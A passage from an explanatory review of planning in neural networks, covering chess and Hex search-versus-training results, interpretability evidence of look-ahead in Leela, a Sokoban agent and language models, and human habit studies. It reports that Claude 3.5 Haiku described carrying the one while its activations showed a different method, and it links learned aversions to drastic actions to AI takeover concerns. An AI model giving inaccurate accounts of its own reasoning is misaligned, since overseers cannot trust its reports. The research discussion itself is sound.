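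Making the transformers larger helped a lot at first. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but roughly doubling the size again added only 40. The researchers didn't know whether still larger networks would close the gap to Stockfish. Adding layers also stopped helping at some point. With the number of parameters held fixed, the share of puzzles solved was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. If extra layers simply let a network look further ahead, we might expect 32 to do better than 16. But the deeper networks were also narrower, which could have cancelled out the benefit.

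Giving Stockfish half a second per move instead of 50 milliseconds improved its ratings, but a small network trained on them solved about the same share of puzzles. At that size, the network's ability to copy the ratings seems to have mattered more than their quality.

The network also needed help to finish games it was winning. When several moves all lead to a certain win, they all fall in the top bin, so the network's scores don't favor the quickest. The network also carries no plan from one move to the next, and may switch between different ways of winning until the position is no longer won. The researchers therefore used Stockfish to choose some moves. If the network gave each of its top five moves a win percentage above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest. This happened only in positions that were already won, so it doesn't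 explain how the network reached them. But it means that a search program sometimes chose the moves of a player whose strength was supposed to come from a network alone.

The smallest network also played Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start of the game. Its rating against bots fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539, a large drop given that most of the rules stay the same. The researchers didn't report how the largest network would do.

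### Cosmo Bobak's objections

Cosmo Bobak, a programmer of chess engines, criticised the first version of the paper, arguing that trying every legal move and rating the results is a search, even if it looks only one step ahead. The revised version still describes the program as using no explicit search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) share Bobak's view in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, where they describe choosing moves with a value network as emulating "a search of depth 1". Bobak's view also fits the usual meaning of tree search.

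However, such a shallow search adds little foresight. In the earlier example with moves A and B, a one-step search follows the network's first ratings and plays A, because it doesn't examine the opponent's reply. It plays B only if the network has learned to account for that reply. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained must likewise get nearly all its foresight from the ratings, which it learned from Stockfish's much deeper searches.

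The revised paper also compares three small networks trained on equal numbers of examples. One learned to rate moves, one to rate positions, and one to name Stockfish's best move directly. In games against each other, the first two were about 250 to 260 points stronger than the third. But the third network learned less from each example, because the name of a move contains less information than a rating. Ruoss and colleagues think this is the main reason it did worse. If they are right, most of the gap comes from the training, not from the one-step search.

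Leela's policy network chooses a move in a single forward pass, without trying the alternatives, and its rating of 2292 is almost the same as the largest transformer's. A program can therefore play at that level without even a one-step search.

Bobak also pointed out that the network would gain nothing from longer time controls. People and search programs generally play better with more time to think, but the network's ratings for a position are the same however long the program waits. It therefore fails the test for strict planning, just as the network-only version of AlphaGo does in Garfinkel's example. The revised paper doesn't answer this objection. The only rating it reports against people comes from blitz, and a grandmaster would be harder to beat with two hours to think than with three minutes.

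A program also plays better when it can choose how to divide its time among moves. Both versions of Stockfish in the table took about 1.5 seconds per position. The version that labelled the data had to spend the same time on every legal move and scored 2711, while the version that could concentrate on promising moves scored 2935. The transformer also runs once for every legal move, so it uses as much computation on bad moves as on good ones.

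Finally, Bobak complained that the first version ignored Leela's earlier networks, which could already play well without search. The Leela team made a similar case in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). On puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 for difficulty, the team's newest policy network did better with one forward pass than DeepMind's largest transformer did with one pass for every legal move.

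Ruoss and colleagues largely met this objection. They added Leela to their tournament and acknowledged that, without explicit search, its networks got higher ratings than theirs. But they added a convolutional Leela network, and by then the Leela team had switched to a stronger design.

### Leela's newer networks

Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information from one corner of a chessboard needs at least seven layers to reach the opposite corner, a distance a bishop can cross in one move. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the more it uses to move information, the fewer it has left for working out what to play.

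In a transformer, any square can receive information from any other within a single layer. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the policy of the team's best transformer was 270 Elo points stronger than that of its best convolutional network, with slightly fewer parameters and about 40% less computation per position. The improvement came partly from adapting the network to the geometry of chess, in which two squares a knight's move apart may be more closely connected than two squares side by side.

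The latest published results are in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Its network has 191 million parameters, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, and adjusts how strongly the squares influence one another according to the position. Monroe and colleagues played it against older networks and set the rating scale using the same 2299 rating for DeepMind's largest transformer.

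| Network | Elo with policy only | Elo with value only |
|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | 2374 | 2466 |
| Leela's older convolutional network, 195 million parameters | 2096 | 2168 |
| DeepMind's transformer, 270 million parameters | Not tested | 2299 |

With a single forward pass, the new network outplayed a DeepMind program that runs its network for every legal move, using about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move compared with the program's 427 billion. Without search, it was rated 278 points higher than Leela's older network. Not every step brought a clear gain. In 2024, Monroe and Chalmers measured a policy-only rating of 2347 for a larger transformer, and the difference between that and 2374 is within the margin of error.

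These results suggest that the gap between play with and without search is not fixed. DeepMind's transformer gained only 40 rating points when the researchers doubled its size, while Leela's developers gained several hundred by changing the network's design. The strength of Leela's earlier convolutional networks was therefore not the limit of play without search.

Even so, the new network without search is still weaker than programs that search. On the DeepMind tournament's scale, its policy-only rating is about 480 points below that of Leela using an older network and a 400-simulation search, though this comparison is rough because the two ratings come from tournaments with different players. A better network also improves the search that uses it. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 points over the version with the convolutional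 network. Versions of Leela with networks like theirs have beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments.

Some of the network's play looks like planning. Monroe and Chalmers gave their largest network a position from a famous game in which the grandmaster Nigel Short marched his king up a crowded board to help with an attack. The network chose each of his four king moves in turn. The moves alone don't show whether it looks ahead within its single pass or recognises the kind of position where such a march works.

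### Trading search for training in Hex

Leela and AlphaGo Zero show how much weaker a particular network plays without search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, asked more generally how much extra training it takes to make up for a smaller search.

Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. Jones trained about 200 models by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest networks had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved about 2,800 copies of the models throughout training and had them play one another. To fix the scale of playing strength, he also played the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly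 on boards up to 9×9, and they did as well as MoHex.

While a model was still improving, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. Jones also expressed this as a player with twice its opponent's computation winning about two games out of three. The same odds arise in a simple game of chance where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. A player who draws two numbers against an opponent's one has a two-in-three chance of winning. Jones thought that a Hex player might similarly have a pool of strategies that grows with its computation, but said that the match could be a coincidence.

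During training, all the models searched 64 nodes per move, where a node is a position that the program adds to its search tree. After training, Jones varied the search of the 9×9 models from 1 to 512 nodes per move. He found that a model with 10 times the training computation could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth of the test-time computation.

Suppose a model needs a search of 512 nodes to reach a certain strength. If the size of the search stands for the test-time computation, the exchange rate gives the following results:

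| Training computation | Search needed for the same strength |
|---|---|
| Original amount | 512 nodes |
| 10 times as much | 512 / 15 ≈ 34 nodes |
| 100 times as much | 34 / 15 ≈ 2 nodes |
| About 200 times as much | 1 node |

A program can replace search with learning only until it evaluates a single node, because it has to run its network at least once to choose a move. It then chooses the move using the learned function alone, without search.

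The result surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation at test time than in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across every position that might arise. However, the program has to search again for every move, whereas the benefits of training last.

Whether the exchange saves money depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the original training costs T and running the model over its lifetime costs U. Training ten times as much costs an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of U, so it pays off only if U is more than about 9.6 times T. A company that expects millions of users might train for longer, while someone who needs to solve a single hard problem would do better to search.

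In the debate between Carlsmith's reviewers, Gwern Branwen cited these experiments as evidence that a moderate amount of extra training could replace search. Whether that amount is moderate depends on the size of the original training run. Jones could train a model to perfect play on a 9×9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card, so he could easily multiply a small training run by 200, but a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model could not afford the same increase.

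### Why the exchange rate may not apply elsewhere

Jones said that the smooth relationships he found might be specific to Hex and its simple rules. He hadn't known beforehand whether strength would jump when a model learned an important insight, but he saw no such jumps. In a game or job where progress depends on such insights, ten times the training might replace a lot of search or almost none.

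The boards were also small enough that both MoHex and the best trained models could reach perfect play, so more training could eventually bring a network close to the best possible result. Jones found that the computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. At that rate, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much computation as a 9×9 board. Few tasks outside games have a best possible result that anyone could identify, let alone reach.

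If Go followed the same rule, AlphaGo Zero would need about 530 times as much training to play as well with one forward pass as it does with 1,600 simulations. Nobody has shown that it does, and it may not, because more training doesn't give a network more layers to use on each move. The largest networks in Jones's experiments had only eight layers, which was evidently enough for 9×9 Hex, but a task with longer chains of consequences might need a deeper network or a way to store intermediate results.

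The exchange also depends on training covering the kinds of situation that come up in use. Jones tested his models on the board they had trained on, where self-play could have produced every position. If circumstances kept changing, the developer would have to train on the new ones, while a search program could start work as soon as it had a good enough model of them.

### Search in the training data

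The networks that came closest to matching the play of searching programs were trained on the results of search. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the results of 1,600 simulations per move. DeepMind's transformer learned from 15.3 billion move values that Stockfish calculated by searching. The Chessformer networks learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela searched 600 nodes per move. When Jones trained his Hex models more, much of the additional computation went into the 64-node searches that produced their training games.

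These experiments therefore compare programs that search for each new move with networks that learned from earlier searches, which is amortized planning. Because the networks' training depended on search, the results are compatible with Garfinkel's view that learning without planning is often hopelessly inefficient.

The source of the training examples can greatly affect how well a network plays. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, but on games between human players. This network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but when both networks played with search, AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of starting from random moves.

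A network that learns only from a search program's ratings is also unlikely to become much stronger than that program. Ruoss and colleagues mention this as a reason to think their method is safe, because it has little potential to produce surprising new abilities. AlphaGo Zero's method doesn't have this limit, because its search improves along with its network.

Outside games, the training examples may have to come from somewhere else. A developer who can't write an accurate simulator of a company or a laboratory can't run millions of searches in it, but people's records of their own work may contain the results of a lot of planning. Developers can also let a model try many answers and reward the correct ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. Whatever the source, the developer needs to obtain the examples only once. Anyone who later gets the network's weights can use what it learned without repeating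 the searches or having a program that could run them.

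## Whether trained networks look ahead internally

Nobody programmed a search into the chess network that found Nigel Short's king march, but training could have produced one. We therefore can't tell from the network's design or code whether it looked ahead or used a learned function without planning. To find out, researchers have to examine what the network computes before it outputs a move.

### Probing, patching and ablation

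A network's weights stay the same from one position to the next, but its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, change. Researchers looking for planning inside networks mostly use three tools to study these activations.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain specific information. Researchers record the activations for thousands of positions and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as the move the player will make after the opponent replies. A probe that succeeds on new positions may be reading the information from the activations or computing the answer itself. To distinguish these, researchers train another probe on the activations of a network with random weights, or on the position alone, and compare the results. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

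Researchers use patching to test whether a trained network looks ahead. They run the network on a chess position, then on a slightly altered version, perhaps with one pawn removed. They copy the activations from one place in the second run into the same place in the first, and let the first run finish. If the winning move becomes much less likely, the network's choice depended on information held in that place.

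Ablation tests whether part of a network causes a behavior by removing that part. Researchers set a component or a single connection to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. Almost any network gets worse if it loses enough parts, so they also remove other parts for comparison.

The usual measure of damage is the fall in a move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A fall of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%, because the odds drop from 1 to e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, and 0.22/1.22 is about 0.18.

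### The third move in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used all three tools on a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, with the search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square, such as h4. Components called attention heads move information between squares.

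They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough for them, and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move counting both players' moves. If a network chose the knight move only because of how the position looks now, h4 would have no special importance in its computation.

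Leela's network depends on information about the third move when choosing the first. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly and patched activations from the altered version into the original. Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55. The researchers had chosen alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, so a shallow rule would probably miss the differences.

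One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving it backward in time. The head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. Cutting only the connection from the third move's square to the first's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

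Other heads each link squares that one kind of piece, such as a rook, could move between. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, so that the network couldn't compute what the piece would do there. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Finally, a probe identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

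These results support each other, because the probe found the future move in the activations and the other experiments showed that Leela's choice of move depends on it. But the 92% figure applies only to hard puzzles with one best line that Leela solves. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, as a tree search does.

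In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied whether a network compares lines of play and how far ahead it looks. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents both. Patching showed effects from the fifth move in most types of puzzle. A probe could identify the seventh move, the player's fourth, slightly better than chance, and that seems to be close to the network's limit.

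In both studies, patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect when those squares were distinct from the player's own. Probes suggest that the network represents the replies, many of which were forced or obvious. But minimax depends on finding the opponent's best reply, so nobody has yet shown that Leela's network does a small minimax search.

Garfinkel thought a network might loosely plan within one forward pass if it had a huge number of layers, but fifteen were enough for a chess network to look a few moves ahead. Kokotajlo's prediction that training would produce networks that simulate was closer, though this network learned to predict the results of a tree search, so it had a planner's choices to copy.

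### An agent that learned to plan in Sokoban

A Sokoban agent provides better evidence that planning can arise without a planner to imitate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent by reward alone, with no simulator to consult and no programmed search. In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

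The agent uses a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. Its network has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move. It carries activations from one move to the next, which gives it a kind of memory. Each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the bare board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. They could watch some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, with several growing at once. In one level, the network first formed a short, blocked route, then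 replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight orientations), with a short and a long route in every level. In one set the agent itself could walk either route, and in the other it could push a box along either route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers then added numbers to its activations that, according to the probes, meant "never go here" on the short route and a direction arrow at the start of the long one.

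| Change to the plan | Agent took the long route | With random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| The path of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Editing the planned routes usually changed what the agent did for the rest of the level, so the routes help determine its moves.

Bush and colleagues also gave the agent extra thinking time by making it stand still for its first five steps, which let the network run through its layers 15 more times. The agent then solved some levels that it otherwise failed. With each extra run, the probes' predictions came closer to what the agent later did. A plan can become more settled without becoming better, but the newly solved levels suggest that the agent's plans also improved. The benefit of extra time emerged during training at around the same time as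 the plans became easier to read from the activations.

### How the network extends a plan

A probe shows that a plan exists, but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process in another network with the same design. They found that the network stores its plan in its activations, which form channels. Each channel is a map of the board with one number per square, and some channels represent a direction. A high number on a square in a "push right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square.

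Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network builds the route in stages.

1. It marks a few squares beside the box and the target with possible directions.

2. Small sets of weights, which apply equally to every square, copy each mark to the next square along. Marks near the box spread forwards, and marks near the target spread backwards. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

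3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative. This does the job of backtracking in an ordinary search.

4. If two directions remain possible on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level where right-then-down and down-then-right were equally good, one route was slightly stronger and won within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

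To check that the channels matter, the researchers erased what the network had stored in them from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

AlphaZero's search assigns a value to every line it examines and compares those values, but the Sokoban network doesn't score finished routes. Training penalized each step slightly, yet the network's route channels don't record length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

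They also report that the network solves 4.7% more levels if it gets the opening position ten times before it has to act. Earlier work found that such agents often pause for a few steps on their own, and that their plans change fastest during those pauses. The network can also build longer plans than it normally does. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40 × 40 board.

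Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent they studied is a mesa-optimizer in the sense defined by Hubinger and colleagues, who had no such example to study in 2019. The network does search internally through possible plans. It is more doubtful that it explicitly represents an objective, since its "objective" consists of positive numbers that spread from targets and negative ones that spread from obstacles. Its design also suited the game unusually well, because Sokoban's rules are local and the network's layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second design and a second game, but said it was still unclear whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

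### Winning moves that the network finds and discards

When Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's plan, its behaviour usually changed too. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of chess positions in which Leela's network works out the winning move but plays a different one.

Another study used the same network as Jenner and colleagues, but read off a move after every layer using a method called the logit lens. This method switches off what the later layers add and passes the result straight to the part of the network that picks the move. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 before the first layer to 1670 before the last, and to 2268 with the whole network. Early layers tended to favour obvious captures, and later ones more complicated moves.

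In many puzzles, a middle or late layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the earlier study's filters, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network, given the right first move, assigned each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so it could complete the solution from there.

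Some of the failures seem surprising for such a strong player. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those checkmates take only two moves. Leela's network also has a value output, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

The network looks ahead in these positions much as it does in puzzles it solves, so a failure to look ahead does not seem to explain its mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the same single connection in layer 12 again reduced the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

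The middle layers favour aggressive moves, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, so those layers might pick the right move because it is aggressive rather than because they have computed where it leads. To test this, the researchers looked at puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one connection moved it out of first place in 29.9% of them. So look-ahead determined the top-ranked move in a good share of these cases, though aggression could explain some of the others.

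A learned preference for safety seems to override the winning move. The network replaced that move with a quiet one in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's old handwritten formulas, which measure things like king safety, to score the moves each layer favoured. These moves were more attacking in the early and middle layers and more defensive in the late layers.

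They then tested this explanation by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the network's activations to change its behavior. Using positions from ordinary games instead of puzzles, they calculated a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it just before the last layer. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect.

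To check whether the training target caused the fault, the researchers took the search whose results the network learns to copy and ran it on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so the network would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and a preference that helps the network in ordinary games carried over to positions where it loses a win. The last layer, at least, helps the network overall, adding about 600 Elo points even though it discards so many winning moves.

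These results show that a network can look ahead and still not play the move it finds. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela's network computes the winning line, and this makes the winning move more likely, but the combined effect of other parts of the network outweighs it. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would therefore wrongly expect it to play a mate in two. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a tester who saw the network miss the mate would wrongly conclude that it couldn't find one.

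This also bears on the dispute between Carlsmith and Garfinkel. Garfinkel argued that an agent could foresee what a drastic action would achieve and still reject it because of an aversion learned in training. Leela's network does something similar with sacrifices. But one small change to the activations restored most of the discarded moves, which gives some support to Carlsmith's worry that such aversions might not hold up.

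### Planned rhymes and planned code

Language models are harder to study because there is no list of correct future words to look for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit".

The researchers used a tool that breaks activations down into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to one recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In another test, they inserted a feature for an unrelated word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of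 the poems they examined, though the tool may have missed some.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of evidence into a general test. A feature counts as part of a plan if it represents a word the model will write later, and if suppressing it early changes the next word, removes the later word, and changes something between them. If the feature matters only when the model writes the word, the model is improvising.

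Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was given the carrot couplet and wrote a good line ending in "habit", but none of its features passed the test for planning. The model seems to have produced the word at the last moment by combining the sound of the rhyme with the idea of a compulsion. Two models can therefore do the same task by different means, and a reader couldn't tell from the poems which one had planned.

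The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one exercise, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the model wrote that number, when it was about to write a comma that made room for the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. Across the study's 60 programming exercises, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

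Larger models may plan more. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model needs to already represent "accountant" internally. The smallest models always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, and suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but did much better when the researchers made those features five times as strong.

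Hanna and Ameisen count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. They had the models complete 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme in advance, but that representation seldom shaped the words before the rhyme. *What's the plan?*, a 2026 paper that uses simpler methods on many models, reports that steering can change which rhyme a model produces or which answer it gives to a question. A rhyme that can be steered this way meets Hanna and Ameisen's first requirement, but not necessarily the second.

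### Answers built from many small rules

A network can also get good results from a collection of heuristics, without a general algorithm. Chess has many useful ones. For example, a network could learn from the arrangement of the pieces alone that attacking two pieces at once with a knight is often good.

The Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another handled only the last digits, in effect storing the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, but they found no sign of that method in its activations. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues in 2025 that similarly concluded that language models can do arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics instead of one general procedure.

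The small rules such a model learns can apply well beyond its training examples. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude was about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. That year was 1995, which follows from the volume number and when the journal started. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

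A network can use rules and look-ahead together. Leela's network does both in the forgotten puzzles, and its chosen move follows the rule. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position, and they chose their puzzles because simple rules were likely to fail on them. A network can plan in one position and follow heuristics in another, and its parts can differ in this way even in the same position, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two the network does as a whole.

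### Loose planning, strict planning and how far ahead

The Sokoban agent is the only one of these networks that clearly plans in the strict sense, since extra computation time improves its performance without further training. The experiments on the other networks show planning in the loose sense at most.

| Network | Furthest look-ahead shown | Loose planning | Strict planning |
|---|---|---|---|
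| Leela's policy network | Third move clearly, seventh weakly | Yes, in hard puzzles | No, one pass has a fixed length |
| Sokoban agent | More than ten steps, often to the end of a level | Yes | Yes, with a modest gain |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | One line of verse | Arguably, in some poems | Not shown |
| Gemma-2-2B | About eight tokens in the sorting exercise | Arguably, in some code | Not shown |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | The next word or two | Only in a minimal sense | Not shown |

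The language models are borderline cases. A model can hold "rabbit" in its activations as a target and write towards it, but none of these experiments shows the model simulating what would happen if it wrote one line or another. The Sokoban agent comes closer, since it extends routes square by square according to where each push would take the box.

These horizons are very short compared with the plans that worry Carlsmith. A couplet ends within a few words, and seven half-moves are a small part of a chess game. The language models in these studies are small or old by 2026 standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with size, so the largest current models may look further ahead. But they may not need to, because a model that writes out its reasoning can keep a long plan in the text.

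## How people combine planning, habit and recognition

Psychologists have long asked how much human behaviour comes from simulating the future and how much from repeating what worked before. They mostly have to infer the mechanism from people's choices, because they can't switch off a person's search, as AlphaGo Zero's operator can, or edit the activations in a person's brain. To do this, they use experiments in which planning and habit would lead to different choices.

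### Spoiling the reward

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes outcome devaluation, the classical test of habit. An animal learns to press one lever for food pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then make it ill after it eats one of the flavours away from the levers. Finally, they return it to the levers, which no longer produce food, and see which one it presses.

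A model-based animal knows which flavour each lever leads to, so when one flavour seems bad, it presses the other lever. A model-free animal has stored only how much reward each action brought in the past. The illness happened elsewhere and didn't change those stored values, so the animal shows no preference between the levers. The experimenters withhold the food because a model-free animal could otherwise learn from the first unpleasant pellet. The second lever lets them tell whether the animal is avoiding one flavour or has lost its appetite.

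Animals usually pass this test early in training. After long practice, under some conditions, they may keep pressing for food they no longer want. The same animal can therefore begin by planning an action and end up doing it from habit. Researchers have also found that the two kinds of behaviour depend on different brain regions.

### The two-step task

Devaluation lets researchers observe an animal's response to a change only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) wanted a test they could repeat hundreds of times with the same person. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, they had 17 people each complete 201 rounds of what psychologists now call the two-step task.

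In each round, the person first chooses between two symbols, X and Y. X leads to the blue place 70% of the time and the pink place 30% of the time, while Y does the reverse. In either place, the person then chooses between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly throughout the experiment, so the person has to keep learning.

Suppose someone chooses X, which rarely leads to pink, but lands in pink this time and wins money there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose X again, because that choice led to a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose Y instead, because the reward was in pink and Y leads there more often.

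A small calculation shows why. Say the person had valued both places at 0.50, and the win raises the value of pink to 0.60. The expected values of the two first choices are now

X: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53

Y: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to Y, even though Y did not lead to the win. Both kinds of learner react the same way after a common route, but they react in opposite ways after a rare one.

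| What happened last round | Model-free learner's next first choice | Model-based learner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Common route, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare route, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Rare route, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

People used both habit and planning. On average, a reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the effect depended on the route, as expected from planning. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which each person's choices follow a weighted mixture of the two sets of values. The mixture fitted better than either method alone, with median weights of 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Individually, 14 of the 17 people showed the effect of reward, 10 showed the effect of planning, and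 7 showed both.

Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. They looked at the ventral striatum, which many researchers thought handled only model-free learning. It responds when a reward is better or worse than expected. The scans showed that these expectations also reflected knowledge of the routes, and more so in people whose choices showed more planning. Daw and colleagues thought this challenged the idea that the brain has a separate model-free learner.

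*Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* lists more than a dozen later studies that also found that a mixture of planning and habit best fits people's choices. In a related experiment described in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Gläscher and colleagues taught people the routes before telling them what each destination was worth. Anyone who chose well immediately must have used their knowledge of the routes, because they had not yet received any rewards that could build a habit. The influence of that knowledge then declined quickly.

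### Habits that look like plans, and plans that look like habits

Agreement between studies is weak evidence if they all misinterpret their results in the same way, and researchers have since found other explanations for the behavior attributed to planning and to habit.

Some habits look like planning. Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that treats the last round as a cue and, over many rounds, learns rules such as "after a reward in pink, choose Y". These rules produce the behaviour in the model-based column of the table, but the learner never works out where Y leads. If told that the routes had been swapped, it would still have to relearn its rules by trial and error, whereas a planner could change its choice at once.

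A learner can also store how often it expects to visit each later state after choosing an option, instead of storing rewards. Psychologists call this a successor representation. To value the option, the learner multiplies each expectation by the state's current value and adds the results. In the two-step task, it would store 0.7 and 0.3 for X and do the same sum as above without simulating the steps. It could pass a devaluation test, because a change in the food's value would immediately change the result.

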